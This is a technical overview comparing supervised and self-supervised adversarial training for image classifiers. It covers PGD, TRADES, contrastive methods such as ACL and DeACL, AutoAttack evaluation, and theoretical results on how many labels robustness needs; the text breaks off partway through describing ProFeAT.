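# Self-supervised versus supervised adversarial training: robust accuracy and label efficiency

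## The two training methods and how robustness is scored

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to stay correct when someone has slightly altered a picture to cause a mistake. In the usual, supervised version, every training picture has a label such as "cat" or "truck", which the training procedure uses at every step. In 2020 two research groups published methods that do most of the training without labels. They train the encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into a vector of features, on unlabelled altered pictures, then fit a classifier on top of it. These methods are attractive because people have to label pictures by hand, and adversarial training needs much more training data than ordinary training, as Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) point out in *ProFeAT*.

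How the two training methods compare depends a good deal on how the trained network is attacked and how the classifier is attached to it.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is a picture that differs very little from one the network classifies correctly, and that the network nevertheless puts in another class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it formally. Let a classifier $g$ give a score $g_k$ to each possible class $k$, and suppose that it correctly puts the picture $x$ in class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

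$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

An attack succeeds if the model gives its highest score to a wrong class, the altered picture is within the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ of the original, and all $d$ of its values are still valid intensities between 0 and 1.

Most work measures the distance $d(x,z)$ in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit for the small photographs in the CIFAR datasets is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Croce and Hein use an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

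Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If an $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the picture moves a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, far outside the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. An $\ell_2$ attacker can change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. Robust accuracy should therefore be reported with the limit used.

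### Supervised adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the supervised method its standard form, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ the true label, $S$ the set of permitted changes and $L$ the classification loss. The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimization is ordinary training, but on the attacked picture.

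Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each value in the picture to increase the loss. The attack moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest point inside it. If a step moves the value 100 from the example above to 109, the projection sets it back to 108. After some number of steps, often about ten during training, the optimizer updates the weights using the resulting picture. Both the attack and the weight update use the label, since the attack increases a loss that contains $y$ and the weight update decreases that same loss.

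TRADES, the supervised baseline in much of the later literature, uses the label more sparingly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that robust error is the sum of two things: the share of clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. They then bound the second share by a quantity with no label in it. The loss that follows, in the form that people usually train with, is

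$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)}_{\text{uses the label}} \;+\; \beta \max_{x'} \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)}_{\text{no label}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities for the clean picture, $f(x')$ the same for the attacked one, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$ and set it to 1 or 6 in their main experiments.

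Suppose there are two classes, with the true one written first. The network predicts (0.9, 0.1) on the clean picture and (0.6, 0.4) on the attacked one, and the penalty has a weight of 6. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The second term, the penalty, is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226. The total is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46, nearly all of it from the penalty, although the network classifies both pictures correctly. If the label were the other class, the first term would rise to −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, but the penalty would stay at 0.226 because it compares the network's two predictions and doesn't use the label.

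The order of the two predictions is a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first, which would change the 0.226 to 0.311. The TRADES attack also needs no label, since it searches for the $x'$ whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean picture, so the algorithm adds a little random noise before the first step to give the attack a direction to follow.

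Zhang and colleagues remark that one could also estimate the second term from unlabelled pictures, since it ignores labels. But this term is not enough on its own, because a network that gives the same answer to every picture has a penalty of exactly zero. In their analysis of a toy problem, the solution collapses to such a constant classifier as the penalty's weight grows without bound. Training with no labels at all therefore needs something else to make the network distinguish between different pictures.

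### Training without labels

Contrastive learning uses each picture's own identity in place of a label. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, SimCLR, for ordinary, non-robust training. For every picture in a batch, SimCLR makes two augmented views, each with its own random crop, colour distortion and blur. An encoder turns each view into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a shorter vector $z$. The two views of one picture form a positive pair. Views of all the other pictures in the batch are negatives, so a batch of 512 pictures supplies 1,022 negatives for each pair. After training, the projection head is discarded and the encoder is kept.

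The loss is known as InfoNCE, a name from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*; SimCLR's own variant is called NT-Xent. For a positive pair $a$, $b$ and negatives $i$ it is

$$\ell_{\text{NCE}}(a,b) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau) + \sum_i \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_i)/\tau)}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction has the form of a probability, and InfoNCE is the cross-entropy for picking the partner view from among the candidates, so it resembles the supervised loss with one "class" per picture.

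The augmentations determine what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph mostly share a colour distribution, so a network could match them by colour histogram alone and learn little else. Distorting the colours prevents this. Supervised training works with much milder augmentations.

To make this adversarial, one puts an attack inside the loop, as in the supervised case. A single training step runs as follows:

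1. Draw a batch of unlabelled pictures and make two augmented views, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, of each.
2. Compute the InfoNCE loss for the pair.
3. Run PGD on the values of $t(x)$ to raise that loss, staying within $\varepsilon$ of $t(x)$. The attacked view's vector moves away from its partner and towards those of other pictures.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss with the attacked view in place.

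As an invented example of the third step, suppose the temperature is 0.5 and there are two negatives. Before the attack, the similarity to the partner is 0.8 and the similarities to the negatives are 0.2 and 0, which gives a loss of 0.41. The attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises the similarity to the first negative to 0.6, which increases the loss to 1.22. The weight update is then meant to reduce the loss. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, write supervised and self-supervised adversarial training in one notation and conclude that both use the same min-max scheme and differ mainly in the objective inside it.

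#### Joint training: RoCL and ACL

Two early methods follow this recipe closely and learn the features and the robustness in one run. In Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), which Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proposed, the attacked view $t(x)^{adv}$ joins the clean partner as a second positive. Leaving the negatives out of the notation, the loss is

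$$L_{\text{RoCL}} = \ell\big(t(x);\,\{t'(x),\, t(x)^{adv}\}\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(t(x)^{adv};\,\{t'(x)\}\big).$$

The first term compares the clean view with two positives and sums their exponentials in the numerator of the InfoNCE fraction. The second uses the attacked view as the anchor and compares it with the clean partner. Kim and colleagues call the attack "instance-wise" because it is meant to make the network mistake one picture for another, regardless of their classes.

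Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL) appeared at about the same time. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, considered attacking both views, attacking only one, and running a clean pair and an attacked pair side by side. They settled on the last, which they call the dual stream:

$$L_{\text{ACL}} = \ell_{\text{NCE}}\big(\tilde x_i, \tilde x_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}\big) + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{NCE}}\big(\tilde x_i+\delta_i,\, \tilde x_j+\delta_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}^{adv}\big).$$

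Here $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ are the two augmented views, and PGD optimizes the changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ together over five steps to make the views as dissimilar as it can. The two terms have equal weight by default. Both streams share the weights $\theta$ and differ only in their batch-normalization parameters, $\theta_{bn}$ and $\theta_{bn}^{adv}$. Batch normalization rescales features by their mean and spread, which differ considerably between clean and attacked images, so a single set of parameters would fit neither. By default, Jiang and colleagues use the attacked stream's parameters for fine-tuning and testing.

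#### Two-stage training: DeACL

Joint training uses the same settings to learn useful features and to make them robust, but the two goals call for different settings. Contrastive learning usually uses strong augmentation and small weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), while supervised adversarial training has its own customary settings for both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind TRADES, handle the two goals separately in DeACL, the method they introduce in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*.

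In the first stage they train an ordinary encoder with SimCLR on clean pictures. It has no defence against attacks. In the second stage they freeze it and use it as a teacher: for each picture $x$ it supplies a target vector $z_1$, which takes the place of a label. A second encoder $f_2$, the student, then trains on

$$L_{\text{DeACL}} = D\big(f_2(x),\, z_1\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_2(x^{adv}),\, f_2(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 2,$$

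where $D$ is a cosine loss that falls as two vectors turn towards the same direction. The student is the encoder that people then test.

This loss has the same form as TRADES, with the teacher's vector $z_1$ in place of the label. The first term pulls the student's features for the clean picture toward $z_1$, and the second penalizes any difference between the student's clean and attacked features, using the cosine loss instead of the KL divergence. The TRADES attack maximizes this penalty, whereas the DeACL attack drives the attacked features away from $z_1$. The second stage needs no negatives because the teacher has already spread different pictures over different directions, and the student learns that arrangement through the first term.

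### Where labels come back in

A self-supervised encoder outputs feature vectors rather than class predictions, so researchers must attach a classifier and train it on labeled data before they can score the encoder. Three ways of doing this are common in the literature.

The standard linear probe freezes the encoder $f$ and trains a single linear layer $\phi$ on clean, labelled images by minimizing $\mathrm{CE}(\phi(f(x)), y)$. Since $\phi$ is never trained on attacked images, any robustness of the full network must come from the encoder.

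Kim and colleagues added the adversarial linear probe, which they call robust-linear evaluation. The encoder stays frozen, and the linear layer trains on attacked pictures:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(\phi(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Both the attack and the fitting now use labels. The attack must backpropagate through the encoder to reach the pixels, but the encoder's weights stay fixed.

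Adversarial full fine-tuning unfreezes the encoder and applies supervised adversarial training to the entire network, with the encoder starting from its pretrained weights instead of random ones. It is naturally compared with the same supervised training from a random start. Papers differ in the loss they use. Zhang and colleagues, for DeACL, write the loss as cross-entropy on attacked pictures, while Jiang and colleagues use the TRADES loss with weight 6 for 25 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

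| Method | Encoder weights | Pictures used with labels | What the labels can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe | frozen | clean | the linear layer |
| Adversarial linear probe | frozen | attacked | the linear layer |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | trainable | attacked | the whole network |

"Without labels" thus describes how the encoder was trained. All three methods may still use every label in the training set, so label savings need to be tested in separate experiments. Addepalli and colleagues rely mainly on linear probes. They argue that full fine-tuning changes the pretrained network a great deal, which makes the result depend on settings such as the learning rate, but they acknowledge that full fine-tuning is the case that matters in practice.

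### Attacks as tests

Testing uses held-out images and keeps the network's weights fixed. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. The attacker normally knows the true labels and has full access to the network, including its gradients. Testing also uses PGD, usually with more steps than in training. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

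Any such score is an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein identify several reasons why PGD can miss them. Its step size is fixed, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. It also doesn't adjust to how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. A third reason is the cross-entropy loss. If a network's raw scores, or logits, for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, multiplying all its logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the top class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD stops moving. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network only looks robust.

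AutoAttack is their remedy, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture found so far.
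- **APGD-DLR** has the same machinery and another loss, the difference of logits ratio. With $z_y$ as the true class's logit and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ as the largest and third largest, the basic form is $-(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)/(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})$. For the logits 5, 3 and 1 it equals −0.5, and it still equals −0.5 after multiplication by 100. AutoAttack runs a targeted variant, which tries to push the picture into each of nine chosen wrong classes in turn.
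- **FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, also targets nine classes, but it looks for the smallest change that alters the decision instead of the largest loss within the limit.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the network 5,000 times per picture.

Robust accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack used. Suppose a network classifies 85 of 100 clean pictures correctly, one attack breaks 30 of these, and another breaks 28, including five that the first attack missed. Robust accuracy is then 50%, lower than the 55% or 57% that either attack would give alone. The same network can therefore score differently under PGD-20 and AutoAttack, and the AutoAttack score is usually lower.

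Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

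### Datasets and networks

Most experiments comparing the two training methods use CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, which makes it much harder to classify. STL-10 also has ten classes, but most of its images are unlabelled because its creators intended it for research on unsupervised learning. For both CIFAR datasets, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on perturbations is 8/255, or about 0.0314, though the original TRADES experiments used 0.031.

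ResNet-18, the usual encoder in self-supervised work, is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections around its layers that help gradients flow backward during training. WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger residual network based on the design introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). It has 34 layers and is 10 times as wide as a plain residual network. Supervised results often come from this larger network, including the main CIFAR-10 results in the TRADES paper, so a comparison between a self-supervised ResNet-18 and a published TRADES figure may reflect a difference in network size as well as in method.

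## What theory says about labels and robustness

Adversarial training overfits badly on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network with PGD. It fit the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. More training data should help, but labeling it is expensive. Theoretical work since then has mostly concerned whether the extra examples need labels, and in the simplest model they don't.

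### The two-class Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues analyse a problem that one can nearly solve by hand. An example is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label,

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The positive class is centred on $\mu$ and the negative class on $-\mu$, and every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Since $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, its typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The attacker may change each coordinate of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

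A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The best attack on it is known exactly, so nobody has to approximate it with PGD: move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the true class by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the resulting robust error as

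$$\text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|} - \frac{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The first fraction is the classifier's average margin on clean examples, in standard deviations. The second is what the attack takes off it. Without the second fraction, the formula gives the clean error.

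Carmon and colleagues set the noise to $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$, so that about $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary classifier to reach mediocre accuracy. Suppose $n_0 = 10$, $d = 100{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1. Then $\sigma$ is about 31.6. A classifier that knew $\mu$ and used it as its weights would have a clean margin of 10. The attack would reduce this to 5, which is still enough to avoid almost all errors. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the difficulty is finding it from data.

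The obvious estimate of $\mu$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the labelled examples. With ten examples, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 10. The clean margin is about 1, which gives a clean accuracy of 84%. The attack reduces the margin by about 4, so robust accuracy falls to roughly 0.1%. Noise in the weights does limited harm on clean examples because its effects largely cancel across the 100,000 coordinates. Under attack the effects add up, because the attacker chooses the harmful direction for each coordinate based on its weight.

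Averaging more examples reduces this noise. In the original setting of Schmidt and colleagues, where a single example gives a clean error of at most 1%, the average needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples to reach a robust error of 1%. They also prove that any learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ labelled examples has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is close to chance.

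The gap depends on the data as well as on robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also consider examples whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each matching the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness came easily on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

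### Replacing most labels with guesses

Carmon and colleagues show that the additional examples in the Gaussian model can be unlabelled. Their procedure is self-training:

1. Average $y_i x_i$ over $n_0$ labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$ to each unlabelled example $\tilde x_i$.
3. Average $\tilde y_i \tilde x_i$ over the unlabelled examples to get the final classifier.

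The number of unlabelled examples required is, up to a constant,

$$n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

For the numbers above, this quantity is 10 × 0.25 × 100 = 250. For a robust error of at most one in a thousand, the theorem requires 288 times this quantity, or 72,000 unlabelled examples, while the matching result for labelled examples requires 4 times, or 1,000. The theorem for unlabelled examples also requires $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$, here 25, to exceed an unspecified constant.

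Applying the robust-error formula to the example gives a better idea of what happens at moderate sizes. All robust accuracies here are against the exact worst-case $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the first classifier, which is 84% accurate, produces the pseudo-labels.

| Examples averaged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled | 84% | about 0.1% |
| 250 labelled | over 99.9% | about 68% |
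| 250 pseudo-labelled | 99.9% | about 22% |
| 1,000 pseudo-labelled | over 99.9% | about 94% |

Robustness starts to appear at around 250, and a few times as many are enough for a good classifier. Both pseudo-labelled rows use only ten true labels.

This works even though 16% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, because the wrong labels weaken the signal in the average without changing its direction. A correctly labelled example contributes $+\mu$ plus noise to the average, and a wrongly labelled one contributes $-\mu$ plus noise, so the signal is $(0.84 - 0.16)\mu = 0.68\mu$. Only the direction of the weights affects a linear classifier's decisions, and the noise still shrinks as examples accumulate. Making up for the weaker signal takes $1/0.68^2$, or about 2.2, times as many examples.

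The first classifier's mistakes, however, aren't independent of the noise, because the noise is part of the input it labels. Carmon and colleagues handle this by splitting the noise into the part along the first classifier's direction and the part along the other $d-1$ directions. Pseudo-labels depend only on the first part. The noise in the other 99,999 directions is independent of them and averages out as usual, and what remains along the first classifier's direction is too small to matter.

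The proof requires the first classifier to be only somewhat better than chance. It uses a lower bound of $\tfrac16\mu$ on the signal, which corresponds to about 58% correct pseudo-labels. This pessimistic bound accounts for most of the large constant, because a signal six times weaker requires 36 times as many examples. A loose bound on the noise doubles that number. If only 50% of the pseudo-labels are correct, the signal vanishes and more unlabelled data does not help. Irrelevant images also weaken the signal. If only half the unlabelled examples belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, self-training needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many images in total.

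At $d = 100{,}000$, the lower bound for supervised learning is weaker than the general statement suggests. In Carmon and colleagues' version, it is the same 250 divided by $8\ln d$, or about 2.7, so it rules out only learners with one or two labelled examples. The simple average fails with ten labels at this size, but the bound does not prove that every other learner does too. With $n_0 = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it proves that only when $d$ exceeds about two million.

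### Splitting the robust error

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached the same conclusion independently. They start from a bound that resembles the split behind TRADES:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[\exists x' : f(x')\neq y]}_{\text{robust error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr[f(x)\neq y]}_{\text{classification}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Pr[\exists x' : f(x')\neq f(x)]}_{\text{smoothness}},$$

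where $x'$ ranges over the permitted alterations of $x$. If an attack succeeds, either the classifier was already wrong on the clean picture or the attack changed its answer. Like the TRADES penalty, the smoothness part uses no labels, so unlabelled pictures are enough to reduce it.

The smoothness part is also larger in practice. Uesato and colleagues point to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255. Of its 54 points of robust error, 13 were present before any attack and 41 came from predictions the attack changed. In their survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) credit this kind of split with enabling the use of unlabelled data.

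The classification part still needs labels, since a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly smooth. Uesato and colleagues consider two ways of combining the parts. One penalises changes in the network's current predictions on unlabelled pictures. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, uses it to assign fixed pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones, and runs supervised adversarial training with those pseudo-labels. They prove that, in a Gaussian version of the second method, one labelled example and a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Apart from constants, this is the result of Carmon and colleagues with $n_0 = 1$. There is no matching theorem for the smoothness penalty, although the argument for it is more general.

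### From pseudo-labels to contrastive encoders

Both self-training theorems assume that the classifiers are linear, that the classes are far enough apart for a nearly perfect robust classifier to exist, and that the first classifier is usable. Real images may not satisfy these assumptions. The procedure also involves no adversarial training. In this model robustness comes from estimating $\mu$ accurately, and step 3 averages only unattacked examples. The theorems show that unlabelled examples can make this estimate accurate enough, which is weaker than showing that a deep network can be adversarially trained without labels.

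These theoretical results give even less support to contrastive pretraining. A pseudo-label carries class information from labelled examples to unlabelled ones, and RoCL and ACL use nothing similar during pretraining. The Gaussian model also has no encoder, so it can't be used to study whether the features these methods learn separate the real classes. DeACL's teacher vectors are more like pseudo-labels, but they are also produced without any labelled examples.

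For contrastive training there is a separate line of theory. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove that an encoder's loss under attack on later classification tasks, averaged over tasks, is bounded by its contrastive loss under attack. With one negative per pair, and leaving out a term that shrinks with more training data, the bound is

$$\text{robust classification loss} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{con}} - \tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}.$$

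Here $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss under attack, $\tau$ is the chance that a negative comes from the same class as the picture, and $\ell(0)$ is the loss of an encoder that can't tell pictures apart. With ten equally common classes, $\tau = 0.1$. If the loss is logistic and scaled so that $\ell(0) = 1$, a contrastive loss of 0.4 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.33 on two-class tasks. An encoder that maps every picture to the same vector has a contrastive loss of 1, so the bound is also 1 and guarantees nothing.

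The weak point of Zou and Liu's bound is its assumption that the two members of a positive pair are independent draws from the same class, such as photographs of two different cats. Actual contrastive training uses two crops of one photograph, because without labels there is no way to tell which other photographs show cats. The bound also doesn't measure how many labels are needed. The classifier it places on the encoder uses the exact average feature vector of each class, and estimating those averages would require labelled pictures.

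Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, give a contrastive counterpart of the smoothness split. They bound the cross-entropy under attack by the clean cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the adversarial contrastive loss. This avoids the assumption about pairs, because each pair is a picture and its own attacked version. But the result doesn't bound the clean loss, so it doesn't address whether a few labels are enough to make that loss small. It also multiplies the contrastive term by a constant for how sharply the classifier's loss can change with the features, which may be large. Under both results, robustness follows if contrastive training reaches a low loss under attack and the features suit the classes.

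### Label counts without the Gaussian assumption

A more general question is how many examples suffice for any distribution of the data. The standard measure of a family of classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) uses a robust version, in which a classifier must also give each point's label to all permitted alterations of that point. This number is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

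If some classifier in the family has zero robust error, the robust version of the VC dimension alone roughly determines how many labels a semi-supervised learner needs. The learner also needs about as many unlabelled examples as a supervised method would need labelled ones. Like self-training, the algorithm learns a first classifier from the labels, then runs a robust learner on that classifier's pseudo-labels. For some families, a supervised learner needs at least on the order of $n$ labels, where $n$ can be arbitrarily large, while the semi-supervised learner needs a fixed number of labels and about $n$ unlabelled examples. Non-robust learning has no such gap in this worst-case setting.

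Zero robust error is a strong assumption, and the saving in labels shrinks without it. If the best classifier in the family has robust error $\eta$, the small label count guarantees only that the learned classifier's robust error is at most about $3\eta$. This bound is 30% when $\eta$ is 10%, and it is uninformative when $\eta$ is above a third. Attias and colleagues prove that no method can get below about $1.5\eta$ in general with so few labels, and that coming close to $\eta$ can take as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning. Robust error on CIFAR-10 is well above zero, so this less favourable case is the relevant one.

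Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) obtain similar label counts with a simpler algorithm in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. They relax the goal slightly by comparing the learner with the classifier that does best against a somewhat stronger attacker. The algorithm tries every possible labelling of the unlabelled set, keeps a classifier for each labelling that a classifier can fit robustly, and uses the true labels only to choose among these classifiers. For 250 unlabelled examples there are about $10^{75}$ labellings, so the result shows how many labels are enough in principle, but the algorithm is impractical.

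The most recent result on supervised robust learning, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), proves that the number of examples needed is only linear in the VC dimension, where the best earlier bound was exponential. The method trains robust classifiers on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. When a classifier with zero robust error exists, the bound is of the same order as for ordinary learning, so in the worst case robustness no longer appears to need more data. This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. For linear classifiers the VC dimension is about $d$, far above $\sqrt d$, and their gap appears because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on the Gaussian data. "Robustness needs more data" is therefore a claim about particular kinds of data. The label saving of Attias and colleagues still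 holds, since the robust dimension can be much smaller than what supervised learning requires.

### Adversarial pretraining across tasks

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that robustness can carry over from pretraining to tasks the model was not trained on. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models. It receives labelled examples, called demonstrations, and a new point to classify, and its weights stay fixed from task to task. Each task is a two-class Gaussian problem in a randomly rotated coordinate system. During pretraining, the attacker alters only the point to be classified, not the demonstrations.

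After adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks with $N$ demonstrations each, the robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest achievable by any classifier by at most a constant times $(1/\sqrt T + 1/N)$. Ordinary pretraining generally leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited data. Exceptions include Schmidt and colleagues' model with spherical noise, where the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one under Kumano's $\ell_2$ attack.

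This is the closest that theory has come to justifying robust pretraining, but it covers only supervised pretraining, in which every task and every demonstration has labels. The proof also assumes that the tasks have the same mean and covariance apart from the rotation, that the attack is too weak to cancel the mean, and that the model has enough layers for the complexity of the covariance. Even after this pretraining, robust prediction on a new task needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ labeled demonstrations, whereas ordinary prediction needs one to come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error.

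## Benchmarks with every label available

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of training is to train one encoder with labels and another without, then fit a linear probe on each using every label. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 labelled training images and 10,000 test images.

Unless the text names another classifier or attack, the scores below come from standard linear probes, and robust accuracy means accuracy against AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

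### DynACL and ProFeAT

Most of the comparable scores come from the papers behind two later methods, DynACL and ProFeAT, which build on ACL and DeACL.

DynACL, by Luo and colleagues, responds to a conflict over augmentation. The strong augmentation that contrastive learning relies on also makes the training pictures unlike the test pictures, which costs robustness. DynACL keeps ACL's clean and attacked streams and weakens the augmentation as training goes on. The strength $s$ is 1 for the usual crops and colour distortions and 0 for horizontal flips alone. At epoch $t$ of $T$ it is

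$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}.$$

With $K = 50$ and 1,000 epochs, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs. Over the 1,000 epochs, the weight on the clean contrastive loss falls from 1 towards 1/3, and the weight on the attacked loss rises from 1 towards 5/3.

DynACL++ adds a short second phase. It clusters the encoder's clean features with k-means and uses each image's cluster number as a pseudo-label. It first trains a linear layer on the frozen encoder to predict these pseudo-labels, then trains the whole network on them with TRADES for about 25 epochs. The method uses no true labels, but its second phase is otherwise ordinary supervised adversarial training.

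ProFeAT, by Addepalli and colleagues, starts from DeACL's arrangement of an ordinary SimCLR teacher and a robust student. DeACL compares the two encoders' features directly. ProFeAT also compares them after SimCLR's projection head. It reuses the teacher's head for both encoders and keeps it frozen. Writing $T$ for the teacher's features and $S$ for the student's, the loss on the features is

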